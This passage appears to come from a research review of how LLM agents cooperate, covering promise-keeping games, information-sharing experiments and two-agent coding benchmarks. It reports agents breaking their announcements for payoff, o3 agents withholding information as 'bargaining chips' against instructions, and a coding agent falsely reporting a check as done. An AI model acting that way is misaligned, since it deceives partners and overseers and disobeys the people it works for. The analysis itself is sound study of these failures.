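In the first study, the model had no part in making the announcement, which appeared as one line in the prompt. The researchers looked for any mention of it in the model's short explanation of its final choice. In the second, the researchers used the planning prompt to ask the agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say in public, so the agent had to state both together. They then compared the planned action with the announcement, so an agent could count as having premeditated its departure from the announcement without using a word like "lie".

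Both descriptions could fit the same agent. It could plan to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one, then justify its order by the payoff alone. The studies also used different models, and the first did not repeat the game.

The planning step may have produced some of the premeditation. Asking an agent separately what it will say and what it will do suggests that the two might differ, and the agent saw its plan again just before choosing. Researchers could test this by dropping the planning step in some games and checking whether agents break their announcements as often. They could also assign announcements within the three-step design to measure how much writing its own announcement affects an agent's choice.

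The first study, at least for GPT-5 mini, best fits the cause in which the agent's statement never guided its action, out of the five candidate causes of a say–do gap. The second study fits better with agents pursuing another objective, the payout that the prompt told them to maximise. The agents in both studies were able to act, unlike a chatbot that promises a reminder it has no means to send.

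### Whether talk helps

Announcements might improve play even when they aren't binding. Lorè and colleagues had pairs of small models (7–9 billion parameters) play four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message from each player before every choice. Messages cut the rate of switching actions between rounds from 63.8% to 18.9% and raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 58.6% to 82.1%.

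Cheap-talk theory predicts no such gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the pattern across games helps explain it. In all four games, agents get higher payoffs when both choose action A than when both choose B.

| Game | Best reply | A without messages | A with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Always B | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of the partner's action | 61.6% | 84.4% |
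| Stag hunt | The same as the partner's action | 70.6% | 89.1% |
| Harmony | Always A | 70.5% | 89.9% |

Messages helped about equally in every game, more likely because they steadied erratic play than because they worked as credible promises. Credible promises should matter most in the stag hunt and hardly at all in Harmony, where an agent should pick A whatever its partner does. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen 2.5 7B agents and 83.2% of Granite 3.3 8B agents switched actions after every round. Falcon 3 7B was steadier and gained much less from messages. Its cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma rose from 70.5% to 79.8%, while Qwen's rose from 43.7% to 90.5%.

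The content of the messages mattered too, at least for Qwen. In replays of the same games, the partner's real message lowered Qwen's expected switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4 points. Presented as the partner's message, those unrelated sentences raised switching by 8.2 points. The study measured whether agents stuck to an action, not whether they did what their messages said.

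Discussion also helps in longer simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource, such as the fish in a lake, for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what the others took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, 50 tons remain and the stock recovers completely. If each takes 15 tons, the remaining 25 double to 50, and trying to take 15 tons each again would empty the lake.

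Most of the models exhausted the resource, and even the best kept it going in fewer than 54% of runs. Removing the discussion increased overuse. The researchers attribute much of the failure to agents not working out the long-term effects of their catches. Results improved when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the survival rate is a poor guide to current ones. The type of failure is still informative, because an agent that sincerely agrees to fish sustainably can break the agreement by miscalculating a sustainable catch.

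### What makes an agreement bind

Agents can also keep an agreement because breaking it would no longer earn them more points. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of removing this incentive in four social dilemmas, with six models told to maximise their own points. It left out cheap talk, or non-binding messages, because in theory such messages do not change how many points an agent gets by defecting.

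A contract changes the payoffs by making players compensate each other for certain actions. In the five-player public goods game, suppose everyone signs a contract to pay the others 1 point for each token withheld. A player who would have earned 11 by giving nothing now owes 5 and keeps 6, which is less than the 7.5 they would have earned by cooperating.

A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a rule that all players know in advance. For example, it might contribute 5 tokens on behalf of each player if all five delegate, and nothing otherwise. A player who stays out and contributes nothing then earns 5 tokens, instead of the 7.5 they would earn if everyone delegated. The agents in *CoopEval* had to propose these contracts and mediators themselves, then vote on which proposal to use.

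The other arrangements let agents respond to past behaviour but do not bind them. Under repetition, the same players meet again and can retaliate. Under reputation, partners change each round, but agents can see a new partner's record. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

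| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a contract or other arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected. With contracts, the same models under the same selfish instruction achieved most of the possible gain from cooperation, so they could cooperate when doing so raised their own payout. This supports the view that many broken promises in such games come from the incentives and the instruction to maximise payout.

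Agents can still fail to act on what they know under binding arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o recognise that delegating to the mediator was its best option, then choose at random to "stay unpredictable". It scored only 0.243 under mediation. Agents also don't always share the gains evenly. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.138, which is more than it would score under full cooperation and therefore came at its partners' expense, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.557.

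After selection, repeating the game worked almost as well as contracts, so agents don't always need an enforceable agreement if they can respond to each other's behaviour. But GPT-5.2 never cooperated with copies of itself over ten rounds of the diner's dilemma. Retaliation is harder to target in a group of five, because ordering the expensive dish to punish one diner raises everyone's bill.

Contracts also work only if someone can see what each agent did. For the shared settings file, the harness could enforce "I will edit only the bottom half" by rejecting any edit to the top, which would prevent some of the broken promises researchers have seen between coding agents. A promise to check an edit carefully is harder to enforce, because an agent can report a check it never made.

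## Experiments in which helping costs nothing

Agents in the announcement games often broke their word when doing so raised their own payout. Researchers can test how much this incentive contributes to failures of cooperation by removing it. If agents are told to help each other and still fail to when helping would not lower their own payout, the failure must have another cause.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) takes this approach. Ten copies of one model play office workers who need information from each other. Each agent starts with its own set of the 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales data. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task needs four pieces picked at random. When an agent submits a completed task, it earns $10,000 and gets a new task.

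A public directory lists who holds each piece. An agent can ask any holder for a piece, and the holder can send it and keep a copy. Messages are free, and agents can take as many actions as they like in each of the 20 rounds. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and to cooperate with the others.

Each agent earns $10,000 for every task it submits, so sending a piece to another agent doesn't change the sender's own revenue. Group revenue is the total for all ten agents, and it rises whenever a piece lets someone finish a task. A selfish agent would therefore be indifferent to sharing, while an agent that follows its instructions should always share.

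To set a ceiling, the researchers wrote a simple program that requests every missing piece from every agent that holds it, answers every request and submits each task as soon as it can. It requests in one round and submits in the next, so over ten of these two-round cycles, ten agents with two tasks each should finish 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The program averaged 204 because pieces spread during the run, and agents sometimes already held what a new task needed.

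The eight models, all from 2025, fell short of this by very different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks (79% of the ceiling), o3-mini 103 (50%), o3 only 34 (17%) and GPT-4.1 mini 12 (6%). The researchers conclude that capability does not predict cooperation, since the more capable o3 completed fewer tasks than o3-mini and the correlation between task completion and a general capability rating was only 0.16. But with eight models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, which does not rule out a strong relationship.

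### Automating one side of the exchange

A low total could mean that agents withhold information, or that they fail to request it or to submit finished tasks. Yadav, Black and Sourbut tried to separate these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, the system requests every missing piece for the agents each round, and the agents decide whether to answer. The researchers treat any shortfall here as a failure to cooperate. In the other, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit. The researchers treat a shortfall here as incompetence.

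| Share of ceiling | Baseline | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the researchers' scheme well. Its agents reliably answered requests made by the system, but did poorly when they had to make their own requests, even when answers were guaranteed. The bottom three models show the opposite pattern, and the researchers conclude that these models mainly chose not to send information or failed to do so. The conference's lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* goes further and describes many of the models as refusing to help.

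### Why o3-mini did worse with automated requests

The o3-mini agents answered 94.6% of requests at baseline, so they did not seem unwilling to help, yet oddly they completed a third as many tasks when the system sent requests automatically. The appendix gives two further measures for each condition. The response rate is the share of requests that received a truthful answer, and it can exceed 100% when agents also send pieces unasked. The submission rate is the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. Each cell below shows the baseline result, then the result with automated requests.

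| | Response rate | Submission rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 108.1% → 95.9% | 99.8% → 96.2% | 161 → 202 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.7% → 93.8% | 89.7% → 93.4% | 132 → 185 |
| o3-mini | 94.6% → 76.5% | 95.4% → 60.7% | 103 → 35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 45.4% → 65.0% | 95.1% → 70.5% | 79 → 38 |
| o3 | 60.1% → 61.7% | 44.6% → 42.6% | 34 → 31 |

When requests were automated, agents still had to submit their own tasks, so the experiment did not test sharing alone. o3-mini and GPT-5 mini became much worse at submitting finished tasks, which doesn't involve helping anyone. An unsubmitted task takes up one of the agent's two places, so no new task can replace it. GPT-5 mini answered a larger share of requests than before but completed half as many tasks.

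A response rate of 76.5% also doesn't easily explain why o3-mini reached only 17% of the ceiling. The system repeats its requests every round. If each of four missing pieces has a 76.5% chance of arriving in any round, all four arrive after 1.9 rounds on average instead of one. Submitting takes another round, so a task takes 2.9 rounds instead of two, and agents that acted without delay would still reach about two thirds of the ceiling. Withholding could have a larger effect if the same few pieces never arrived, because a task that lacks one piece occupies its slot for the rest of the run.

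Overload is a plausible alternative explanation. Each turn, an agent has to read its messages, answer requests and submit finished tasks in a single response. Multiplying messages per task by completed tasks gives a rough estimate of 450 messages per run among o3-mini's agents at baseline and 820 with automated requests. At the reported response rates, the number of answers would have risen from about 220 to 350. These estimates suggest that the agents sent more answers but finished fewer tasks.

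Other research also finds that agents can fail to use information they have. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) reports that models can have difficulty using even complete messages. In the ledger experiment described earlier, irrelevant text alone made Qwen3-8B lose count.

But message volume cannot be the whole explanation. By the same estimate, o3-mini had only two or three requests per agent per turn, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did better with automated requests than without. GPT-5 mini's estimated message count was a little over 800 in both conditions. Perhaps agents that no longer write their own requests pay less attention to their own tasks, but the study did not test this.

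The high scores with automated sharing show that o3-mini can request and submit when it has little else to do. That condition guarantees agents answers, but it also relieves them of answering others. The scores are therefore weaker evidence of competence than high scores would be if agents had to request, answer and submit at once.

Some of the appendix figures also call for caution. A second table covering the same o3-mini baseline runs gives a response rate of 70.5% instead of 94.6%. If 70.5% is correct, the rate did not fall with automated requests. The submission rate also can't match its definition exactly. If o3's 34 completed tasks were 44.6% of those that became ready, about 43 ready tasks went unsubmitted, but ten agents can have only 20 tasks open at a time. The measure may count a waiting task again in every round.

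In the study's test with 20 agents, the response rates of all eight models and the simple program are exactly 85% of their ten-agent figures after rounding. This looks like a common adjustment to the earlier numbers rather than nine separate measurements, so the lower rates may not show the effect of a heavier load. The reported drop in o3-mini's submission rate, from 95.4% to 46.8%, also compares different quantities. The second figure is the number of tasks it completed divided by a nominal maximum of 400, and the comparable ten-agent figure is 51.4%.

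A cleaner test would automate submission as well as requests, so that the agents only have to share. Researchers could then vary the number of requests per turn. If agents answered nearly all requests when there were few and missed more as the number grew, overload would explain the failures better than deliberate withholding, because an agent that withholds on purpose should do so even when it receives a single request.

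### Bargaining in o3's private thoughts

The evidence that agents withheld information deliberately is stronger for o3. Its agents answered only about 60% of requests in both conditions, and in their written reasoning they often treated information as something to trade. One described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". In each turn, agents write "private thoughts" that the others cannot see. Yadav, Black and Sourbut searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5 mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's.

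For o3-mini, the figure was 0.1%. Its analysed thoughts came from runs that averaged 27 completed tasks, far below its baseline of 103, so they include the kind of failure in question. If o3-mini was withholding information on purpose, it almost never said so in its private thoughts.

The search counts every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones such as leveraging the directory. Several models' thoughts also come from runs outside the baseline, so the comparison between models mixes conditions. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. Still, the difference between 39.3% and zero is too large to come from a few misread words, and it fits o3's poor record of answering requests.

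Some of these thoughts may come from a mistake about the rules, though the researchers call them evidence of deliberate strategy. One o3 agent wrote: "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Agents keep every piece they send, so it did not need to wait. The example prompt in the appendix does not state this rule, and it describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which could suggest that the sender loses it. An agent could learn the rule by checking that a piece it had sent was still on its own list. Until then, withholding might have seemed a sensible way to protect its ability to finish tasks for the group.

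A separate study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), found poor information sharing in only 29 of 456 transcripts with communication failures. Agents far more often contributed little of use (186) or accepted weak reasoning and ignored good evidence (156).

### A group goal beside individual revenues

The experiment removes any direct reward for withholding, but its prompt gives agents two measures of success. The stated goal is the system's revenue. A "Revenue Board" just below it lists each agent's earnings in dollars and marks the receiving agent's own entry "(YOU)". In the appendix's example, that agent has $80,000, and the others range from $30,000 to $120,000. The prompt does not display the group total.

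The board is consistent with the instruction, since an agent can share everything without lowering its own revenue. But it also lets agents compete. An agent that wants to rank first is worse off whenever another agent finishes a task, so not sharing serves that aim even though it earns no revenue. The study mentions competitive objectives as a possible interpretation of the results.

An agent could also gain from bargaining. Sharing leaves the sender's revenue unchanged only if it doesn't change how other agents behave later. Over 20 rounds, an agent might expect to get missing pieces sooner by offering its own in exchange. This gains it nothing and slows everyone down if its partners follow their instructions and answer every request, but holding a piece back can look worthwhile if it expects them to bargain too.

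Yadav, Black and Sourbut find it striking that o3 developed market language despite "no market mechanics or financial framing", but the prompt provides some basis for that language. It places the agents in a company, shows their earnings in dollars and attaches a numerical value to each piece of information. It also warns that agents can alter the values they send, which halves the revenue from the recipient's task. Even so, an agent that takes this setting for a market is ignoring the instruction to cooperate.

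### A protocol, a bonus and hidden rankings

The researchers then tried three changes. The first gave agents a protocol that spelled out the best strategy, which was to request what they needed, send what others requested and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a $1,000 bonus for each piece it shared truthfully. The third hid the revenue board, the public system messages and the agent's memory of its own private thoughts.

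| Change in completed tasks | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| GPT-5 mini | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| o3-mini | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6% | −5% | −15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2% | +1% | +1% |

Yadav, Black and Sourbut conclude that a protocol of explicit steps helps models that lack competence, while a bonus helps models that are unwilling to cooperate. The results for o3 support this best, since the bonus raised its total from 34 tasks to 100. The results for GPT-5 mini do not support it, because the researchers classed that model as unwilling, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. The protocol is also a poor test of competence alone, since one of its three steps is an instruction to share.

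Even o3's improvement may not reflect greater willingness to help. With the bonus, its response rate rose from 60.1% to 68.6%, but its submission rate rose much more, from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus did not reward submitting. Pieces that arrived sooner may have made the tasks easier to track. The bonus could also work partly by reminding o3 to share. Researchers could separate the effect of the reward from that of the reminder by testing an equally prominent reminder with no bonus.

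Hiding information tests the effect of the rankings even less directly. Agents could no longer compare themselves with their peers, but they also had less text to read and no longer saw their earlier thoughts about trading. GPT-4.1 mini's output rose from 12 tasks to 25, and any of these changes could be the cause. Claude Sonnet 4's output fell by 15%, perhaps because it had used some of the missing information to keep track of progress, though its results varied widely between runs. Removing only the revenue board would show whether the rankings matter.

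### Partners without a shared convention

Agents can also fail when they share their entire score and have nothing to withhold. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must work with an unfamiliar partner without agreeing on anything beforehand. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself. In cross-play, it plays with an agent developed independently. A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play means the agents rely on habits their partners don't share.

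Their simplest test is a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall and can do one of four things:

- turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost
- leave the light off, at no cost
- remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5 points
- end the game for 1 point

Unless Alice has ended the game, Bob then either guesses the animal or stops and takes half a point. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice and Bob share all points, so this is a common-interest task.

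If both agents take "light on" to mean "cat", they earn 10 points. They also earn 10 if both take it to mean "dog", and nothing in the rules favours either convention. Suppose Alice uses the light, Bob guesses according to his own convention, and the two conventions match with probability *q*. The expected score is

10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points if Bob guesses what he sees. Using the light is better only if *q* is above 0.75. With an unfamiliar partner, *q* should be about 0.5, so using the light would earn about 0 points on average.

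The prompts explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high score in it, but many still used the light. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It also wrote that it could not be sure of its partner's choice, but it chose "light on" for "cat" anyway. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, never stated the coordination problem. It called "light on = dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong. Gemini described the problem correctly but acted as if it had solved it, which is a knowing–doing gap in a common-interest task.

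Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that specify both players' moves. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 points in self-play but −0.51 when paired with programs by other models, far below the safe 5. Some models put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, and matched "cat" with "off". Either rule is easy to justify, but programs that use different rules fail to coordinate.

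Programs by the same model could also be incompatible. Claude Opus 4.5's programs averaged 9.17 points alone but −7.50 when the researchers paired programs from separate runs, although this average covers only three pairs. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%. It then turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it was. The model acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, although no such convention existed.

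More capable models do not reliably do better. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low reasoning effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. Grok 4.5 went from 26% to 49%, and GPT-5.6 Sol only from 6% to 11%. More reasoning lowered GPT-5 mini's average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often made up a convention and assumed that its partner would follow it.

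People often coordinate without talking by choosing whatever stands out, which game theorists call a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that agents built from different models or prompts may face many equally valid actions and succeed only if they choose the same one. But different options can stand out for different reasons. In another of Hayler and colleagues' games, agents could coordinate on either the lever with the highest reward (1.01) or the one marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 followed the arrow in all six runs.

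These results rule out selfishness and rivalry as causes, but not a failure to reason about the partner. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that Cat and Dog can't distinguish weak theory of mind from a failure to notice that no convention exists. They also observed that agents were reluctant to lose 5 points by removing the wall. An agent may therefore understand its partner's uncertainty and still give too much weight to a guaranteed loss.

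### A rule against arbitrary conventions

The researchers' remedy is a short set of principles that developers could agree to put in every agent's prompt. Agents that follow them reject any action that depends on a convention they could swap for an equivalent one. With these principles in their prompts, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in all 80 Cat and Dog games, in every pairing. Worked examples from three other games did not make them as reliable. The programs' cross-play average rose from −0.51 to 4.46.

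The agents could therefore carry out the safe strategy and were willing to accept the sacrifice it required. But at least in Cat and Dog, they did not reliably apply the principle without a prompt. The rule nearly states the answer to this game, though, and it helped much less in most of the other games.

The rule can also make agents too cautious. In a ten-round game much like Cat and Dog, agents can establish a convention in the early rounds and use it for the rest. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the rule, but with it they took the safe option every time and scored 50.

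In another game, two agents had to cross a fragile bridge that collapsed if both stayed on it too long. The collapse rule raised Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate from 14% to 30%, because each agent tended to wait for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues point to a similar real deadlock in which two Waymo driverless cars met at a narrow passage and each tried to let the other through.

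## Benchmarks of agents doing joint work

Some benchmarks give agents a whole job, such as adding features to a program, rather than one small part of joint work, such as turning on a light or sending a sales figure. They save both the agents' conversation and the finished product, so researchers can compare what each agent said with what it built.

### Two coding agents and one merge

CooperBench contains 652 coding tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, Khatua and colleagues give two agents different features to add to the same library. Each agent sees only its own feature description and works in its own copy of the code, which its partner can't see. The agents have separate tools for messages and files, and a message from one agent appears in the other's next prompt. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but they overlap. In 77.3%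 of tasks, even the researchers' own reference solutions conflict with each other.

When the agents finish, a program merges their changes with Git, the standard tool for combining versions of code. Git reports a conflict when both agents have changed the same or neighbouring lines. If the plain merge doesn't pass the tests, the program tries keeping both versions of the conflicting lines, then gives the conflict to a small model trained to resolve trivial ones. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features, so this is a common-interest task.

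For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

| | One agent | Two agents | Pair's rate as share of solo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

Khatua and colleagues report that the two best models solved about 25% of tasks when working in pairs, roughly half their solo rate. They call the difference between solo and joint work the coordination gap. Coding skill predicted the size of this gap poorly. MiniMax-M2 solved far more tasks than Qwen3-Coder alone, but almost the same number in pairs.

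On 46 easier tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if every extra agent brings another feature that has to work. But if each agent's chance of success had stayed the same, the rates would have been 57% with three agents and 47% with four, so agents in larger teams also seem to have interfered with each other's work.

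### Fewer conflicts, no more successes

The researchers also ran every pair without the message tool. The table shows the share of tasks that passed after the plain Git merge and after all the repairs.

| | Plain merge, no messages | Plain merge, messages | After repairs, no messages | After repairs, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
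| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but made no significant difference to final success. For GPT-5, fewer conflicts raised success under plain Git by almost half. This advantage disappeared once the repair program fixed similar conflicts for pairs that didn't exchange messages. The study therefore shows that messages didn't help agents build compatible features, though they would have helped a team without the repair program.

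### A missing check and an ignored plan

In one failed run, an agent promised its partner, "I will add bypass check at lines 100–104, happens FIRST in get()." A bypass check is a condition that lets a function skip its usual steps. The agent later reported the work as done. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and relied on that report, but the check was missing after the merge.

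This looks like a broken promise followed by a false report, but a merge can also delete code. In another run, Git reported no conflicts even though one agent's rewrite of a class had deleted functions that its partner had added. To tell which happened, a researcher has to check the agent's own copy from before the merge.

Another pair of agents was adding filters to prompts.py. Agent A said it would edit the file and call a function that Agent B was writing, and B said where it would insert its own code. A then wrote its part as if B's code would not exist, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues treat this as a failure to take in the partner's plan, but it could also count as a broken commitment, since A had said it would call B's function.

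*AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes a third case. Agent A warned agent B that adding A's section header and identifier type to B's branch would create a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including both. It did, but its pattern for the identifiers left out the curly braces. The merge kept B's version, and the tests failed.

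B ignored a warning but did exactly what it had announced, so it showed no gap between what it said and what it did. It may even have been trying to prevent a conflict, because Git accepts identical additions from both sides, though this only works if the two copies are identical.

### What the 50 coded failures can show

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each one a main cause.

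| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | A partner clearly said what it was doing, and the agent acted as if it were not | 42% |
| Commitment | The agent did not do what it had promised | 32% |
| Communication | The agents did not exchange what they needed, for example by leaving a question unanswered | 26% |

The sample is too small to rank the causes, because the true share could be about 29% to 56% for expectation and 21% to 46% for commitment. The prompts.py case also shows that one run could easily fall under two headings.

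Another limit is that all 50 runs failed. Pairs that succeed may also break promises and ignore plans. If they do, these faults explain less than the table suggests. To check, researchers would need to code successful runs in the same way, without knowing how each run ended.

The headings also don't match the five candidate causes of a say–do gap. An "expectation" failure could mean that the agent misjudged its partner or that it lost track of the code. A "commitment" failure could come from a slip in execution, like those single agents make when carrying out their own plans.

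Khatua and colleagues suggest that a deeper cause is training, which teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, whereas an agent in a separate workspace has to accept its partner's word. They did not test this idea, and the bypass case is evidence against it, because the partner trusted a claim that turned out to be false.

### Where to edit and what to build

Agents can avoid a conflict and still fail, as one case shows. Jinja, a library for filling in text templates, has a function that groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option called case_sensitive that defaults to False, so that "CA" and "ca" end up in the same group. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same short list at the top of the function, where two separate edits would conflict.

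The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own version. It then reported that case_sensitive was set to True, the opposite of what the feature needed. Agent 1 did not correct this, and the pair failed.

The agents had agreed on where to edit, which Khatua and colleagues call spatial coordination, but not on what to build, which they call semantic coordination. Git conflicts depend mainly on spatial coordination, while passing the tests also requires semantic coordination. This helps explain why messages reduced conflicts without raising the success rate.

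The researchers add that a single message stating the default value would have prevented the failure, which is probably too hopeful. By their own account, Agent 1 had already said that the value should be False and explained why, but Agent 2 never confirmed it. A better safeguard would have been a message that Agent 2 had to answer by repeating the value, or a shared test of the default.

### How fair the solo comparison is

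The single agent has a big advantage over the pair because it reads both feature descriptions at the start and sees every edit, while each member of a pair has to learn about the other feature from messages. Comparing the pair's rate with the solo rate therefore measures the combined effect of splitting the job and splitting the information, but not how often each agent would have failed at its own half.

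In a revised version of the study, presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues partly address this problem by looking at tasks in which each agent could implement its own feature alone. The best models still failed as pairs on about half of these tasks. Coding difficulty can explain only some of these failures. An agent that has implemented a feature once may fail on another attempt, and if each agent had a 90% chance of repeating its success, 19% of pairs would fail even without any coordination problem.

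The revision also adds pairs of human developers, who solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for agents. Separate workspaces and divided information don't make the tasks unworkable, then. The comparison doesn't show why the developers did better. They may have understood each other's plans, or they may have had more practice with shared code. The revised study lists trouble with version control tools among the agents' failures.

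### Newer models and a faulty test set

The January scores are out of date. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-5.5 working alone, as two equal peers, and as a leader with one team member.

| | Alone | Two peers | Leader and member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 652 tasks | 55.5% | 50.5% | 61.8% |
| 469 tasks without known faults | 66.3% | 59.1% | 74.4% |

The coordination gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-5 but 5 for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 peers could also share work through Git, so better tools may account for part of the improvement. With a leader, a shared task list and a shared notepad, two agents did better than one. The gap remains for Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 26 of a subset of 47 tasks alone but 13 as a pair.

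The second row of the table comes from an audit in which Du and colleagues found faults in 183 of the 652 tasks. In one, an option is named "compress" in the description but "compression" in the tests. In another, the tests require an exact error message that isn't in the description. Agents couldn't discover such details by working together. But the faults affect single agents too, and removing them widens GPT-5.5's gap from 5 points to 7, so they don't explain why pairs do worse.

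Two agents may also work for different people and not know about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) contains 155 pairs of requests written for this situation. In one simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants it in descending order. Their agents both rewrite the same line.

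A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both feature requests succeeded on 62% of the tasks that require incompatible edits to the same code. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded on 16%. On tasks where the features only had to share an interface, the single agent succeeded on 86% and the pair on 57%. The large drop on the first group is partly due to task selection, because the researchers kept only tasks in which two separately correct solutions fail when combined. The pairs' lower scores also don't show a failure to cooperate, because neither agent knew it had a partner.

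In the study's other comparisons, telling an agent that it had a partner did not help significantly, and a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally discussed the right parts of the code, but some read messages late or never, and others agreed on a design and didn't follow it. Agents that took turns on one copy of the code succeeded about half the time, so seeing a partner's code apparently helped more than hearing about it.

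### Mazes with half the map missing

Coding tasks mix programming skill with teamwork. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, chose a simpler job. Two agents receive copies of the same 6×6 maze, each with roughly half the cells hidden. Together the copies reveal the whole maze. The agents can talk however they like, but they have to agree on every move. The score is

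score = (*a* − *b*) / *a*

where *a* is the length of the shortest route and *b* is the distance left to the goal. On an eight-step route, a pair that stops two steps short scores 0.75.

The solo agent receives both half-maps and also has to combine them. The comparison is fairer than in CooperBench, because an agent in a pair can remove its partner's disadvantage by describing its whole half-map in one message. Even so, nearly all of the 32 models did reliably worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Two o3 agents scored 0.88 and two GPT-4.1 mini agents scored 0.39, although both models could solve the mazes alone.

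The opening messages may explain this. o3 began by defining a coordinate system, listing every cell it could see and asking for the missing ones. GPT-4.1 mini described only the cells next to the start and proposed continuing from there. Working together, the two models scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In the second case, o3 partly copied GPT-4.1 mini's step-by-step style.

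Davidson and colleagues then let o3 write one opening message before two copies of GPT-4.1 mini took over. This raised the score substantially, although o3 had seen only half the map and could not have worked out the route. GPT-4.1 mini could evidently collaborate much better than it did by default once a stronger model had set up a clear way of describing the maze.

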